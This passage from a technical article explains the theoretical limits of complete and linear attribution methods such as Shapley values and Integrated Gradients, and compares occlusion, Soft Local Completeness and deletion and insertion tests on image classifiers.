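Brightening the pixel raises one model's output, lowers another's and doesn't change the third's. But the output difference is 0.5 in all three models, and only this pixel can receive it, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give the pixel 0.5 in each. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing a feature would increase the output.

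The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here has a narrow meaning: if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score must be the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around its value in the image, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black pixel with a black baseline, for example, does not meet this requirement.
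- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the image, and that continue elsewhere as functions made of two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's question as a statistical test between two behaviours. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the chance that it raises no false alarm when the model has the alternative. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, and any other way of guessing at random also gives a sum of 1. For every test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, the theorem states that

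specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The proof generalises the table. Whatever the model does near the image, which is the behaviour the user is asking about, its output can still take any value at the baseline, farther away. That value determines the score, so models with opposite behaviour near the image can have identical scores.

A worst-case result does not show that the scores mislead about most trained networks, since training might rarely produce such bends. But Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that the failure doesn't require a contrived model. They studied a simple family of one-feature models, f = a·xⁿ - x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for certain baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

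They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. But on images, so did plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME. These three methods aren't complete, so completeness can't be the whole reason for the failure on images. The tests also involved slight changes to single pixels, and predicting their effects is harder than judging whether a large patch matters.

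### How far this favours occlusion

Occlusion fails in the same way as complete methods on questions about small changes, although the theorem does not cover it because it is not complete. The experiments did not include it either. Hiding the pixel in the table lowers the output from 0.5 to 0 in all three models, so occlusion also scores it 0.5 each time. Occlusion and complete methods agree when a model depends on only one feature, and the proof needs only models of this kind.

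Occlusion has the advantage when the question is about hiding the part. Suppose two patches produce an output of 0.9 together and the baseline's output is 0:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Occlusion scores | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether hiding one patch would matter. The occlusion scores show exactly this, because they measure how the output changes when each patch is hidden alone. However, occlusion gives scores of 0 and 0 both to two patches that are each enough on their own and to two patches that the model ignores. Shapley values would distinguish these two pairs.

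This supports only the claim that an occlusion score is reliable for replacing one patch's original content with the chosen fill while the rest of the input stays the same. The claim does not extend to making a smaller change, using a different fill or replacing two patches at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model on suitable inputs, which amounts to a generalised form of occlusion. They prove that enough runs will reliably answer questions about small changes if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but the number of runs can be large. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten watermark pixels affect a model. The user counts it as an effect if changing the pixels by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. Assuming the output can't change faster than the input, detecting such an effect more than 90% of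 the time, with no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 runs.

### Fitting many regions at once

A middle position is to require scores to add up over many parts of the image. Weiss Haddad and colleagues argue that completeness over the whole image is too weak, since rescaling can give even a flat map the right total. When they fitted a map for a jellyfish photograph only to the correct total, the result was mostly noise. With their own method, Soft Local Completeness, they look for scores that also fit the model's output when only a region is visible.

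Suppose a classifier's response to a picture of a great grey owl, measured as its output minus its output for a black image, is 0.8. Weiss Haddad and colleagues black out three different regions in turn, and the response stays at 0.8 each time. The scores of the visible pixels should therefore sum to 0.8 in all four versions of the picture. If no score is negative, every pixel blacked out in any version must score zero, and the central stripe, which was never blacked out, must receive the whole 0.8. If negative scores were allowed, positive and negative scores could cancel inside each blacked-out region, so pixels outside the stripe could have nonzero scores.

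For real images, the method draws a set M of random masks and minimises

loss = (1 / (2·|M|)) · sum over masks m of (1 / |m|) · [f(x with only m visible) - f(b) - (sum of a_i over the pixels visible in m)]².

|M| is the number of masks and |m| is the number of pixels that mask m leaves visible. The square brackets contain the completeness gap for that region. Dividing by |m| spreads each correction over the visible pixels. If a region of 100 pixels sums to 0.5 but the response is 0.8, fitting that region alone adds 0.003 to each of its pixels. The full loss also penalises large scores and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the regional sums are a compromise.

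The method uses 1,000 masks per image, half made of patches 32 pixels wide and half of patches 56 pixels wide. It runs the classifier once on each masked image, then adjusts the scores 500 times without running the classifier again. It also tries 13 settings for how much of the image to show, with 50 masks for each setting and patch size. These trials take another 1,300 runs, compared with 1,000 for the fit.

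If the scores sum to the model's output both for the whole image and for everything outside a region, the scores inside the region also sum to the drop in output from hiding it. Soft Local Completeness is therefore meant to make scores add up the way users often assume they do, though it cannot always achieve this.

### Errors that no map can avoid

Weiss Haddad and colleagues placed two copies of the same indigo bunting side by side. The model's response was 0.9999 for the whole picture, 0.9992 with only the left bird visible and 0.9955 with only the right one. The scores in each half should therefore sum to about 1, and so should the scores in the whole picture, which is impossible because the two halves together would sum to about 2.

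Rounding all three responses to 1 shows how the methods deal with this:

| | Left half | Right half | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft Local Completeness, fitted to these three regions without penalties | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The soft fit undercounts each half by 0.25 and overcounts the whole by 0.5. Its map still highlights both birds, which occluding one half at a time would not do, but its total is further from the response than the Shapley total is.

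No other pair of scores can remove the error. If the halves score L and R, the three errors are 1 - L, 1 - R and 1 - L - R. Adding the first two and subtracting the last always gives 1, so at least one error must be ⅓ or more in size. By the same argument, with n copies of the bird at least one error must be (n - 1) / (n + 1) or more in size, which is about 0.82 for ten copies. A better algorithm can't lower this limit, because the limit comes from giving each part a single number.

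Scoring groups as well as single parts avoids the limit. If each bird scores 1 and the pair scores -1, the sums are correct for either bird alone and for both together. Ren and colleagues use these group scores, called interactions, to reproduce a model's output for every masked input. But an image has so many possible groups that an explanation can show only a few. A heatmap also has no natural place for a group score, because the same patch can belong to many groups.

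### What deletion and insertion tests measure

Weiss Haddad and colleagues judged their maps mainly with tests that change the image gradually. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the probability of the class. A small area under the resulting curve is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and reveals the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. They used black for missing pixels and changed 5% of the image at each step.

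These are some of their results for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with the areas in percent. ViT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Method | Complete? | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | ViT-S: deletion | ViT-S: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Local Completeness | only approximately | 8.3 | 58.3 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 7.8 | 37.1 | not tested | not tested |
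| Grad-CAM | no | 12.6 | 56.7 | not tested | not tested |
| RISE | no | 12.0 | 51.9 | 23.5 | 57.9 |
| Extremal perturbation | no | 11.5 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 60.8 |

On ViT-S, Soft Local Completeness clearly beats the other methods in the table. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients does slightly better than Soft Local Completeness on deletion but far worse on insertion, where three methods that don't aim for completeness beat it. Completeness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on these tests.

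Other comparisons are just as mixed. On the two crescents in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, occlusion scored 0.520, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.487 and KernelSHAP at 0.480. On the 100 photographs, measured by the drop in probability, occlusion scored 0.19, below Integrated Gradients at 0.21 but above KernelSHAP at 0.16. KernelSHAP did no better than a random ranking on the photographs, even though it enforces the correct sum.

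Like the ratings that Pihlgren and Främling used, deletion and insertion results depend only on the order of the pixels. The tests show that fitting regional sums produces a good ranking, but not that the sums are accurate.

Redundant evidence also affects the two tests differently. In the picture with two buntings, a map that ranks all of one bird's pixels first would do well on insertion, since one bird is enough for the class. It would do badly on deletion, because the probability would stay high until the second bird began to disappear. The best patch size also differed between the tests. When Weiss Haddad and colleagues used patches of a single size on ViT-S, deletion scores were best with patches 32 pixels wide, while insertion scores kept improving up to 56. They combined the two sizes as a compromise.

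A high insertion score can even come from the mask itself. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) used a picture of a bird that a network identified with a probability of at least 0.99, while giving "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. When they optimised a map for "frog", its insertion score was still about 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal, so the network can give a label a high probability for a partly hidden picture and a low one for the full picture. They therefore propose testing maps for every label and checking that the insertion score stays close to the network's original probability for that label.

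This is a particular concern for methods that search for masks with a high output. It applies less to Soft Local Completeness, which draws its masks at random. But Weiss Haddad and colleagues also report a variant that chooses among its maps by the difference between the insertion and deletion results. This variant scores higher on the two tests combined, as expected, because it uses those tests to select its map. The ordinary version also has an advantage on the tests, though a smaller one, because it learns from blacked-out patches and the tests black out pixels.

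The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids some of these problems. Its images show artificial birds with five parts, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so a missing wing is not an unfamiliar input. Soft Local Completeness had the best overall score on both networks that Weiss Haddad and colleagues tested. It scored 0.78 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.73 for extremal perturbation, and 0.88 on a larger vision transformer, where two other methods reached 0.87.

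One component of this benchmark comes close to testing regional sums. It adds up the scores inside each part of the bird and compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the logit drops when each part is removed. Weiss Haddad and colleagues define the result as ½ plus half the average rank correlation, so a method with no correlation would score 0.5. Soft Local Completeness scored 0.60 on ResNet-50, which is a correlation of 0.20. On the transformer it scored 0.77, a correlation of 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for RISE. On ResNet-50, the sum of the scores inside a part was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing that part, even though the method had fitted its scores to regional sums.
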